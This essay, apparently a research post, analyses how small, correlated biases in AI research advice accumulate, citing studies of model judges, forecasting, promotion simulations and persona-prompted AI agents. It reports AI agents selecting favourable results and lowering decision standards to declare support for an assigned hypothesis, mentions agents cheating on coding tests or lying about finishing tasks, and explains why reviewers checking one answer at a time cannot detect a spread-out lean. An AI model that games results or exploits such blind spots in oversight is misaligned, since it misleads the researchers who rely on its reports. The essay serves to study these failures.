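Bowkis and colleagues add that correlations can change suddenly. If the next agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Something similar happened with mortgage debt. Before 2008, analysts estimated how closely defaults move together using data from years when house prices had only risen. Their models fitted that data, but the combined losses were disastrous when prices fell. A research team could likewise measure a low ρ on questions with known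 answers when ρ is much higher on the questions that matter.

### Leans that point in different directions

Biases cancel when they favour the method on some questions and count against it on others. Suppose the team's 400 questions fall into 20 kinds of 20 questions each, and the AI system has a bias of 0.1σ per question whose direction is random for each kind. The bias within each kind adds up to 2σ, but the 20 kinds partly cancel, so the typical total is about 9σ (2σ × √20). If every bias had the same direction, the total would be 40σ. Biases cancel less when there are fewer kinds. With four kinds of 100 questions, the typical total is 20σ, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all four biases have the same direction.

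Whether a bias varies in direction depends on what it favors. Many language models, when they compare two responses, are swayed by which one comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this by swapping the order of the two responses and counting how often each model judge changed its verdict. The smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate model from the Chinese company MiniMax, changed 14.7%. This bias is large, but it doesn't favor any particular conclusion, so most of the effect disappears from the total if the team puts the trained model's response first half the time.

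A preference for longer responses is more dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that padding a response with harmless filler also influenced the judges, though the stronger ones much less. If the new training method makes the model write longer responses, this preference will favour the method in every comparison, and reordering the responses won't remove it.

Leniency can cancel too. An AI system that scores too many ambiguous transcripts as honest will do so for transcripts from both before and after the training. The team's figure is the difference between the two deception rates, so if both sets contain about as many ambiguous transcripts, most of the error cancels. Leniency biases the figure only if it affects the two sets differently.

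A bias toward an outcome is the kind least likely to cancel out, because it pushes the answer to each question toward that outcome. In the donation bets, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but most of the errors favoured the good donation. Similarly, a research assistant that preferred positive results might recommend a short test one week and a long one the next, depending on which would make the method look better.

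### Asking more advisers

Several independent advisers would also make tilts cancel, since their leans would differ. How much a team gains from additional advice depends again on the correlation. If k answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. The team's 400 answers, with ρ at 0.05, are worth about 19 independent ones. However many more it collects, they can't be worth more than 20.

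Experiments on this topic mostly measure how correlated the errors are between different votes on the same question. They show whether a team would gain by asking again, but they don't measure ρ across 400 different questions, and nobody appears to have done that for research advice.

The simplest way to add another vote is to ask the same model again. Yang and colleagues tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of responses. They sampled 1, 3 or 5 votes from one model, with the randomness set high enough for the votes to differ, and took the majority. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

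Those figures are a weak demonstration by themselves, because independent votes would not have helped this model. It was worse than a coin toss, and five independent votes at 46.3% accuracy would give a correct majority only about 43% of the time. The results for all the single-model juries are more convincing. When Yang and colleagues predicted each jury's accuracy as if its votes were independent, the median prediction was wrong by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second benchmark. When they included the measured correlation, the errors fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax juries and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries, a level at which five votes give barely more information than one.

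Such high correlations also limit the harm from repetition. Taking the majority of 25 answers raises the rate of kinder replies from 55% to 69% only if the answers are independent. If the system gives nearly the same answer every time, the majority is about as biased as a single answer.

Combining different models helps somewhat more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and fewer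 than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone would make judges err on the same items. To account for this, Kohli simulated independent judges whose accuracy varied with the difficulty of the item. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer grading. The shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the items but was wrongly chosen in about half of the cases where the whole panel failed. Nine models agreeing on such a mistake would look like very strong evidence to a user.

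Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, concludes that adding model reviewers of the same kind adds little independence. It also notes that expert human reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. Such disagreement allows errors to offset one another, though it is usually a complaint about peer review.

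The evidence from forecasting is closer to the questions researchers ask. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events in questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. The outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have known some answers from their training data, but leaving out the questions with signs of this barely changed the correlation.

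Part of that 0.77 correlation would appear among any three forecasters, because their errors are all measured against the same outcome. If two people who have never met both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share beyond ordinary uncertainty about the future.

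All three models erred in the same direction on average, which is more relevant to drift. Claude overestimated the probability that the answer would be "yes" by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. A team that averaged all three models' estimates would still have overestimated by 11 points.

### How much of a lean people absorb

An answer that nobody acts on adds nothing to the drift. If the team follows the AI system's reply on a quarter of its questions and makes its own unbiased choice on the rest, the drift over 400 questions falls from 4 points to 1, and the drift overtakes the noise after 1,600 questions instead of 100. The drift also depends on how much each question influences the result. If ten of the 400 questions, such as the choice of test set, carry half of the total influence, people can halve the drift by settling those ten without the AI system.

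Spiro looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the volunteers' combined forecast before that November with their forecast from the following February. The forecasts did tend to move toward the models' (a correlation of 0.20). But as time passes, people learn more about how a question will turn out, so their forecasts move toward the truth, and the models' forecasts were often close to the truth too. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that separated the two influences:

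change in the forecast = constant + β₁ × (distance to the outcome) + β₂ × (distance to the models' forecast) + error

The pull of the outcome (β₁) was 0.061 and clearly different from zero. The pull of the models (β₂) was 0.023, meaning that the forecast moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecast. This could easily have been chance (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval for β₂ ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the study can rule out a strong pull from the models but not a slight one. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

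There are other reasons not to apply this result to research teams. In February 2023, ChatGPT was about two months old and the three models in the study did not yet exist, so any influence would have had to come from earlier systems with similar errors. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their squared error was about half that of the best model, so they had good reason to ignore it. A research team, by contrast, asks for advice because it lacks the time or knowledge to settle the question itself.

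Spiro also checked whether people's errors had come to resemble the models' errors topic by topic. Across five topics, the correlation between the volunteers' errors and the models' was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Five data points are very few, and a test found that the change could well be due to chance. The earlier match is also uncertain (p = 0.053). On technology questions, people had overestimated the probability of "yes" by 25 points before ChatGPT, and the models overestimated it too. Spiro concludes that the models probably learned existing human biases from their training data.

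If he is right, AI advice may add less bias than it seems to. A team that was already too hopeful about its own methods would have drifted toward them without any AI system. But the team's mistakes would become less varied, because colleagues who disagreed with one another would now be consulting the same AI system, whose answers matched what most of them already thought.

Some researchers reply to Bowkis and colleagues that readers will discount AI-generated research, so the main harm will be wasted effort. On this view, millions of papers by AI systems might change opinion no more than thousands of papers by people would.

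The shared-error formula supports this reply. Suppose that before the project, the team expects a method like this to have an effect of about 3 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 3). The team then measures a fall of 4 points. If it believes the noise is 2 points, it should estimate a real improvement of about 2.8 points. If it knows that the answers share errors and the noise is really 9.2 points, it should estimate an improvement of only about 0.4 points. A team that accounts for shared errors would therefore learn almost nothing from months of research, even if the method works.

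Discounting works on results, but many narrow questions are about what to do next, and a team must either run an experiment or not. If the AI system recommended a larger model over new prompts and the team tested only the larger model, the team can discount the result but still won't have the evidence that the new prompts would have produced.

Staying near one's earlier belief is also safe only if that belief was sound. A company that expects its next system to be harmless, and discounts all the research on the subject, will probably release it. People are least likely to discount advice that agrees with them, and if models have learned human biases, much of their advice will agree with people. Requarth also reports research in which warnings about a biased AI system did not protect people from its influence, which is another reason to doubt that people would reliably discount AI advice.

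### Small biases in promotions

Psychologists disagree about whether small effects generally accumulate. Funder and Ozer argued in 2019 that an effect too small to matter on one occasion can matter a great deal over many occasions. Anvari and colleagues objected that researchers must show accumulation in each case rather than assume it. Their objection applies to the 400 questions, where the model assumes that every answer counts, leans the same way and has a lasting effect.

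The best-known demonstration from human decisions is a computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996). In their simulated company, a small bias against women in performance ratings, repeated over many rounds of promotion, left far fewer women than men at the top.

Two of them later built a more detailed version with companies of three sizes, described in *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007). The largest companies had seven levels and 27,531 managers, and the smallest had five levels and 757. When ratings favoured men, the proportion of women fell with each level, and fell further in larger companies. Robison-Cox and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of competitions between the bottom and the top, which has the same role as N in the additive model. One set of runs combined the larger of two rating biases with random one-year career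 delays for women. In those runs, 6% of chief executives were women in large companies and 16% in small ones. The delays seemed to add little to the effect of the rating bias.

In the simulation, a bias mattered little when the company promoted a large share of the candidates at once. This happened after a new chief executive took over, because everyone on the level below left within a year and had to be replaced. The new group looked much like the level it came from, since small differences in ratings had little effect on who was promoted.

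Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation to find which assumptions its result depended on. The large disparity appeared only with decades of ordinary promotion cycles, a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings, and a low, steady rate of departures unrelated to performance. When people left because they performed badly, or stayed because they performed well, the effect of the bias shrank. The nearest equivalent in research is a test that eliminates bad methods regardless of the AI's advice about them. Alignment research often lacks such tests.

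Meldgin and colleagues also found that differences in the spread of ratings could have a larger cumulative effect than differences in the average. A company that promotes only its highest scorers will favour the group whose scores vary more, even if both groups have the same mean. Similarly, a research team that tries ten training methods and keeps the most impressive one will tend to pick methods with erratic results, even if its adviser is unbiased.

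In these simulations, therefore, small biases add up only under particular conditions, much as Anvari and colleagues would expect. Unlike the additive model, the simulations also include the effect of each round of promotions on who competes in the next.

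## What happens when each answer shapes the next question?

In most real projects, answers influence later questions, which the additive model leaves out. If the AI system reads a result generously, for example, the team will probably spend more of its time on the method that produced it. The same small bias can therefore produce much more or much less than 4 points of drift, depending on whether the team tends to build on errors or correct them.

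### Errors that grow and errors that fade

We can add this to the model by letting the existing drift grow or shrink a little with each answer:

drift(t + 1) = (1 + g) × drift(t) + ε

Here t counts the answers and ε is the tilt, which is 0.01 points per answer in the team's example. The feedback, g, is the proportion by which the existing drift changes from one answer to the next. If g is zero, we are back to the additive model. If g is −0.1, the project gets rid of 10% of its drift between answers. If g is 0.03, the drift grows by 3% each time, like an unpaid debt with interest. Starting from zero, the drift after N answers is

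ε × [(1 + g)^N − 1] / g

| Feedback (g) | Drift after 100 answers | Drift after 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| −0.003 | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 0 | 1.0 points | 4.0 points |
| +0.003 | 1.2 points | 7.7 points |
| +0.03 | 6.1 points | 40 points (the maximum) |

The formula alone gives 45,000 points in the last row, which is impossible. The model deceived users in 40% of conversations before the training, so the apparent fall can't exceed 40 points, and the drift would reach that limit after about 160 answers. Real feedback would weaken long before then. But even feedback of 0.003, which nobody would notice from one week to the next, nearly doubles the drift over 400 answers.

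With negative feedback, the drift levels off when each correction removes as much as each new answer adds. This happens at ε/|g|, which is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 points in the first row. To keep the drift below the 3-point threshold indefinitely, the team would have to remove only about 1/300 of its accumulated error with each question. Even that may be hard, because a team removes an error only when something contradicts it.

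In a research program, negative feedback comes mainly from results that contradict the current line of work. The team might expect a 10-point improvement in the larger model, see only 2, and go back to check how it scored the earlier transcripts. Another group might repeat the experiment with its own test set and fail to find the effect. Such checks don't have to follow every answer. If every 50 answers added 0.5 points of drift and a check then removed half of the total, the drift would never exceed 1 point. However, the check has to use evidence that doesn't have the same bias. If the same AI system chooses the new test set and interprets the results, it may repeat the error the check was supposed to find.

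A team creates positive feedback when it chooses questions to fit what it already believes. The better the method looks, the more experiments the team will run to extend it, and the fewer to find its faults. A promising record also makes a bad result look like an exception. If a transcript shows the trained model lying, and 50 earlier results suggest that the training works, the AI system may reasonably advise the team to check the test for bugs. The team will find some real bugs this way. But if it checks only after disappointing results, it will fix errors that make the method look worse and miss those that make it look better.

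Nobody appears to have measured g for a research program. It is probably less negative in alignment research than in most sciences, because alignment has fewer outside tests.

Feedback also changes how much early answers matter. When g is 0.03, an error in the first answer is almost 19 times as large by the hundredth. When g is −0.1, only about an eighth of an error remains 20 answers later. Because positive feedback magnifies early random errors as well as the lean, it carries projects further from the truth but makes the direction slightly less predictable. After 100 answers with g at 0.03, the drift is 6.1 points and the noise in the sum is 7.8 points, so a useless method would look helpful in about 78% of projects. Without feedback, it would look helpful in 84% of projects, but by a much smaller margin.

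### Giving up a line of research

Drift in this model can always shrink if the evidence changes. But a team that gives up a line of research stops collecting evidence about it, so if dropping it was a mistake, the team may never find out.

Suppose that the team is comparing two training methods, A and B, which are equally good. Each answer moves the evidence one step towards one of them, and the team drops the weaker-looking method once the other is ahead by b steps. If a step favours A with probability p, the chance that A wins is

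1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^b)

| Chance that an answer favours A | Lead needed (b) | Chance that A wins | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 50% | 625 |
| 52% | 10 | 69% | 95 |
| 52% | 25 | 88% | 476 |
| 55% | 10 | 88% | 76 |
| 55% | 25 | 99% | 247 |

A 52% chance is a very weak lean, equivalent to a tilt of 0.04σ, less than half of what the team's example assumes. Yet A would still win more than two-thirds of the time if winning required a lead of 10 steps.

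Requiring a larger lead before choosing a method usually protects a team from a hasty decision, because random errors have more time to cancel out. But if the answers are biased, a larger lead can make the wrong choice more likely, because the bias also has more time to accumulate. Suppose method B is slightly better, so that an unbiased adviser would favour it 52% of the time, but the AI system's bias reduces this to 48%. The worse method then wins 69% of the time if the team requires a lead of 10, and 88% of the time if it requires a lead of 25.

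The loss may be greater for a field than for any one team. If 100 teams used the same AI system to compare these methods and waited for a lead of 25, about 88 of them would drop B, instead of about 50 with an unbiased system. When the methods are equally good, no team has made a bad choice. But only about 12 teams would still be working on B if A later failed in a situation that nobody had been able to test.

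### Scientists who give up too early

Philosophers of science have studied similar failures among researchers who interpret their evidence without bias. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers considering a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

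The new treatment is better, but both experiments go slightly against it. All four researchers agree that such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When they share the results and update their beliefs correctly, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment. Doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so the group learns nothing about the new one from further work on the old one, and it has given up a better treatment for good. The chance that both experiments go against the better treatment is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

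If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, her probability would have fallen only to about 56%. She would have tested the new treatment again and might have discovered the mistake.

An AI adviser could make this failure more likely through biased readings or correlated errors. If the researchers asked it to interpret their results and its readings made a disappointing result 5 percentage points more likely in each experiment, the chance of two disappointing results would rise from 16% to about 20%. If its readings were unbiased but the errors in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would rise more, to 28%.

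Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers were arranged in a circle and saw only the results of their two neighbours. In others, everyone saw all the results. He ran 10,000 simulations for each group, and the circle settled on the better treatment more often than the fully connected group, though it took much longer. A misleading result spread slowly around the circle, so a few people kept testing the new treatment. Among six-person groups with only one person still working on the new treatment, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable group to abandon it in the next round.

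In Zollman's model, a group that pursues a worse treatment always finds out eventually, because its own experiments reveal the problem, but a group that drops a better one may never learn of its mistake. By the same reasoning, a bias against a line of research may do more lasting harm than a bias in favour of one, if continued work on the favoured line produces reliable evidence. Alignment research may not meet that condition, because its experiments test proxies for the behaviour that matters.

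The history of stomach ulcers is an example. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work revived the idea about 30 years later, and they received the Nobel Prize for it in 2005. There is no sign that Palmer or the people who believed him were careless.

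*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* found that the advantage of less connected groups disappears under other values of the model's parameters, so that advantage is not a reason for researchers to always share less. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now writes that there is no simple relationship between a group's connections and the accuracy of its beliefs.

Other work also supports keeping several approaches in use for a time. Wu reports in *Better than Best* that groups whose members always follow the best available solution can get stuck with a poor one, while a more relaxed rule keeps several practices in use long enough to compare them, as long as people don't learn from one another too often. An AI system that recommends the most promising next step to everyone who asks could have much the same effect as the stricter rule. However, *How should we promote transient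 diversity in science?* points out that arrangements that preserve variety can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

### An experiment with assigned beliefs

These models show what might happen if answers are biased and later work builds on them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded every analysis their AI agents tried, so we can see bias build up step by step.

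Miao and colleagues chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question came with a large real dataset. The immigration data covered about 152,000 people surveyed between 1985 and 2016.

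The researchers gave each agent a persona, a paragraph describing a scientist with a strong opinion on the question. For immigration and coffee, one persona was in favour and the other against. For social media and gut bacteria, one believed in the effect and the other was sceptical. Every agent received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and no persona included an instruction to search for a particular result. The researchers ran 20 agents with each of the two personas on each of the four questions, for a total of 160 runs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

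Each run had ten rounds. In every round, the agent fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results and used them to decide what to try next. It could vary things such as the survey question that measured welfare support, the countries in the sample and the factors the model controlled for. After the tenth round, the agent chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On the immigration question, agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with the other persona tended to find that it lowers support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, meaning that for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2 percentage points. In an earlier study, 42 human teams with opposing expectations had analysed the same survey and differed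 by 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The agents' results also looked far more certain than the human ones. The gap in the Z statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

To test whether real patterns in the data caused the disagreement, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any connection with welfare support except by chance. The two personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, so choices about the analysis were enough to create a disagreement even without a real effect. But the gap was less than half as large as with the real data, so the data still limited what results the agents could produce.

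The divergence also appeared on the other three questions. On the immigration question, it persisted when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 instead, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened steadily over the ten rounds as agents looked at their results and chose different models to try next. It widened again when each agent selected its main finding. On every question, the selected model fitted the persona better than the average tenth-round model did. Miao and colleagues conclude that exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the final gap.

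The agents' notes show how the same result could lead them to different next steps. Two agents fitted almost the same simple model and found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona recorded this as a consistent finding. The other agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and decided to control for them in the next round. Both responses are reasonable, and the second agent's choice didn't even help its side, because controlling for country differences made a positive result less likely across all the models the agents tried. The bias was in which results each agent chose to examine further.

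Some choices did favour one side. Researchers can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country (stock) or the number of new arrivals (flow). Models mostly gave negative results when they used stock and positive results when they used flow. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had about twice the odds of using flow. Neither measure is wrong, so this is a clear case of bias within the range of acceptable choices.

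That range was wide and also off-centre. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models from the runs with the two opposing personas and a neutral one, all of which had passed an AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. An unbiased adviser choosing among them at random would therefore usually have found a negative effect. Anyone measuring the tilt here would have to compare the agents' choices with that 71%, because an even split would itself be a lean. (The researchers also use the collection to calculate an "m-value", which indicates how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses.)

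The growing gap fits a feedback model, but it doesn't show that g was positive. A fixed push in each round could also produce a steady increase, and Miao and colleagues did not estimate whether the growth accelerated. The prompts did push the agents repeatedly, since the instructions for every round began by telling them to recall their perspective. Agents given a belief once, with no reminders, might have diverged less.

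A test for bias that compared only the agents' first-round choices would have found almost no difference between the personas. The counterfactual pairs that Betley and colleagues used compare answers to single questions, so they could miss a bias that appears only when an agent must decide how to respond to results.

### What the reviewers passed

After each run, another agent repaired technical errors in the final analysis. Reviewers then decided whether the analysis still contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. They were to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen a different one. This standard is very close to the definition of an acceptable range. The reviewers read a summary of the data, model and statistical method, about as detailed as in a typical published article, but did not see the other 99 models.

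An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed 31 analyses, or 78%. The reviewers did not know that AI agents had written the analyses.

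The human result is weaker than the 78% suggests. The average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses, and reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. Because of the repairs made before the review, the pass rates also don't show how often an agent's unedited work would have passed. Still, the reported persona gaps come only from analyses that passed the AI review, so the gaps remain even without the analyses it considered seriously flawed.

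Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs, so their experiment shows how a bias can build up and get past reviewers, but not how biased a model is when nobody gives it a belief. For the team in the example, the nearest equivalent to an assigned belief may be its own prompts. A researcher who writes "we think our training reduces deception, please analyse these results" gives the AI system a mild version of a persona. Whether such a hint has a similar effect is an open question.

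### Stable estimates and changed verdicts

Evidence on whether an assigned belief changes an agent's estimates is mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times. They then repeated the runs with a prompt describing a scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favours tougher immigration laws.

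The belief affected some of the methods the agents chose but barely changed their estimates. For both agents, the average effect moved slightly away from the assigned belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that could be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had estimated an average effect of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

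Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues used newer AI models, and their agents received the belief without a reminder in each of ten rounds. They compared a belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. They also averaged all the statistical models that an agent fitted, which would have hidden the part of Miao and colleagues' gap that came from the final choice of one model out of 100. Nobody has yet run both designs with the same AI model, so we don't know which difference matters most.

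Alizadeh and colleagues then tried a stronger prompt that told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates still moved very little. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. But the number of its runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

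Claude Code's verdicts changed mostly because it committed to a standard less often. Without the special prompt, 11 of its 20 research plans had a section that set out a decision rule, such as declaring support only if at least four of six measures of welfare support showed a significant negative effect. With the prompt, 8 plans had one, and the number of conclusions that cited a rule fell from 10 to 2. Claude Code openly lowered the standard in only three runs. In one, it counted a result with a p-value of 0.10, twice the usual limit, as support.

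The agent was explicitly told to pick favourable results, so the 18 verdicts are weak evidence of what it would do by itself. But they show that a conclusion can be very different even when the numbers behind it hardly change. This matters for feedback because researchers usually carry the conclusion into their next question. If the AI system summarises a 1-point fall in deception as "the training works", the next question might be how to extend the training, and the next agent might read only the summary. The team would then build on an error that is in the summary but not in the data.

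Zollman's 2025 overview describes a simple case in which passing on conclusions without the evidence misleads perfectly rational people. Several people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue marbles. Suppose you are fourth and have drawn two blue marbles and one red, but everyone before you has said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your draws combined are either tied or mostly red, and you also say "red". The people after you will reason the same way. A long run of matching announcements may therefore reflect little more than the first draw or two, and the group can agree on the wrong colour even if all its marbles together point to the right one. If everyone had shown their marbles, the error would have been easy to spot.

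A sequence of AI agents that read one another's summaries could behave similarly. Ten agents might agree that a method works because the first one said so, and each would have a sensible reason for agreeing.

### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Earlier answers can also influence later ones without changing the question. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied AI systems that judge many items in a single conversation, which developers often do to save money. The systems decided whether code was ready to use, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items, whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The test covered 12 models and 84,088 responses.

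The earlier exchanges shifted the probability of a verdict by about 5 percentage points on average. Relative to the spread of the scores, the effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model was highly uncertain as for items on which it always gave the same answer when asked without the earlier exchanges. Research questions with several acceptable answers are more like the uncertain items.

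Five earlier exchanges had about the same effect as 50, which is evidence against compounding. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so the effect may reach its full size sooner. A constant shift still adds up, and a 5-point push would be enough to turn an unbiased adviser into the AI system in the team's example. But the experiment's mostly one-sided conversations had a nine-to-one ratio, and the team's would be much more balanced.

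The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit concludes that models tend to follow earlier verdicts in the conversation, and that a run of "no" verdicts influences them more than a run of "yes" verdicts. However, the study's scoring formula implies that models said "no" less often after a run of "no" verdicts. A separate measurement of two small models' probabilities supports that reading, because "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history. An evenly split history also had nearly as large an effect as a mostly negative one. If "yes" becomes more likely whatever the earlier verdicts were, the effect is an ordinary bias without feedback, because the AI system isn't copying its own answers.

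The average effect is also sensitive to how unclear responses are treated. About 7% of the responses contained no clear verdict, and Temkit left them out. Under the least favourable assumption about their verdicts, the standardised effect falls from 0.17 to about 0.03.

A team could avoid this influence by starting a new conversation for every question. Its questions would still depend on the earlier answers, though, because they would be about experiments the team had chosen on the AI system's advice.

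## Can a reviewer who checks one answer at a time detect the bias?

A reviewer who reads a single answer can tell whether it is bad, meaning outside the acceptable range, because that depends only on the question and the answer. But the answer contains almost no evidence of whether the adviser leans, meaning that it chooses the same side of the range too often, because a lean is a pattern across many choices.

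A reviewer who checks one answer at a time can't detect a small bias spread evenly over many answers, however careful she is. Her chances improve when a few answers contain most of the bias, or when she can see more than the answer itself, such as the adviser's reasoning or the alternatives it tried.

### What one answer shows

Suppose the team has two advisers, a fair one that gives the kinder reply to 50% of the questions and a biased one that gives it to 55%. Both choose only between replies that a competent reviewer would approve, so all 400 answers from each adviser pass. If the reviewer records only passes and rejections, her records for the two advisers will be identical.

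She could instead use a single answer to judge which adviser wrote it. If she considers the two advisers equally likely and then reads a kinder reply, the odds that it came from the biased adviser are 55 to 50, so the probability rises from 50% to 52.4%. A stricter reply would lower it to 47.4%, and neither change would affect what she does next.

Statisticians often measure evidence of this kind in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If answers follow a bell curve, a single answer from a biased adviser provides on average

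ε² / 2σ²

nats of evidence that the adviser is biased. At a tilt of 0.1σ, that comes to 0.005 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.005. (The version with two possible replies gives almost exactly the same figure.) Moving from even odds to odds of 20 to 1 takes 3 nats, or 600 times as much. Because the formula squares the tilt, an adviser with half the lean provides only a quarter of the evidence.

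The reviewer could also look for answers that go unusually far in one direction. Suppose that the effects of the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that the reviewer knows the average answer of an unbiased adviser. She flags any answer more than 1.645σ to the kinder side of that average. An unbiased adviser would cross that line 5% of the time, and an adviser whose average is shifted 0.1σ toward kindness would cross it about 6.1% of the time. Over 400 answers, she would expect about 24 flags from the biased adviser and 20 from the unbiased one. A reviewer who checks each answer by itself never looks at this total, and it would be weak evidence anyway, because an unbiased adviser would get 24 or more flags in about one project in five.

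Changing the cutoff doesn't help much. If the reviewer flagged every answer on the kinder side of the average, she would flag about 216 of the biased adviser's answers and 200 of the fair adviser's. If she flagged only answers beyond 3σ, she would expect to flag fewer than one answer from either adviser. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, implies that no other rule based on the size of the answer would catch more of the biased adviser's answers at the same rate of false alarms.

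### A few large errors or many small ones

In the team's example, the drift of 4 points, or 40σ, comes from 400 answers with a small average bias. Ten answers that each push the result by 0.4 points, or 4σ, could produce the same drift. In one of them, the AI system might advise the team to throw out a batch of transcripts in which the trained model plainly lied. The table shows how the reviewer would do if she kept her line at 1.645σ.

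| Number of biased answers | Bias in each | Chance that the reviewer flags each one | Average evidence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4σ | 99% | 8 nats |
| 40 | 1σ | 26% | 0.5 nats |
| 100 | 0.4σ | 11% | 0.08 nats |
| 400 | 0.1σ | 6.1% | 0.005 nats |

The total drift is 40σ in every row, but when it is spread over 400 answers instead of 10, each answer contains 1/1,600 as much evidence of bias.

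Per-answer review is therefore a good way to catch large single errors. These include many of the failures that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as an agent cheating on a coding test or lying about having finished a task. A team would be making a serious mistake if it stopped checking individual answers because the checks can't detect a small bias.

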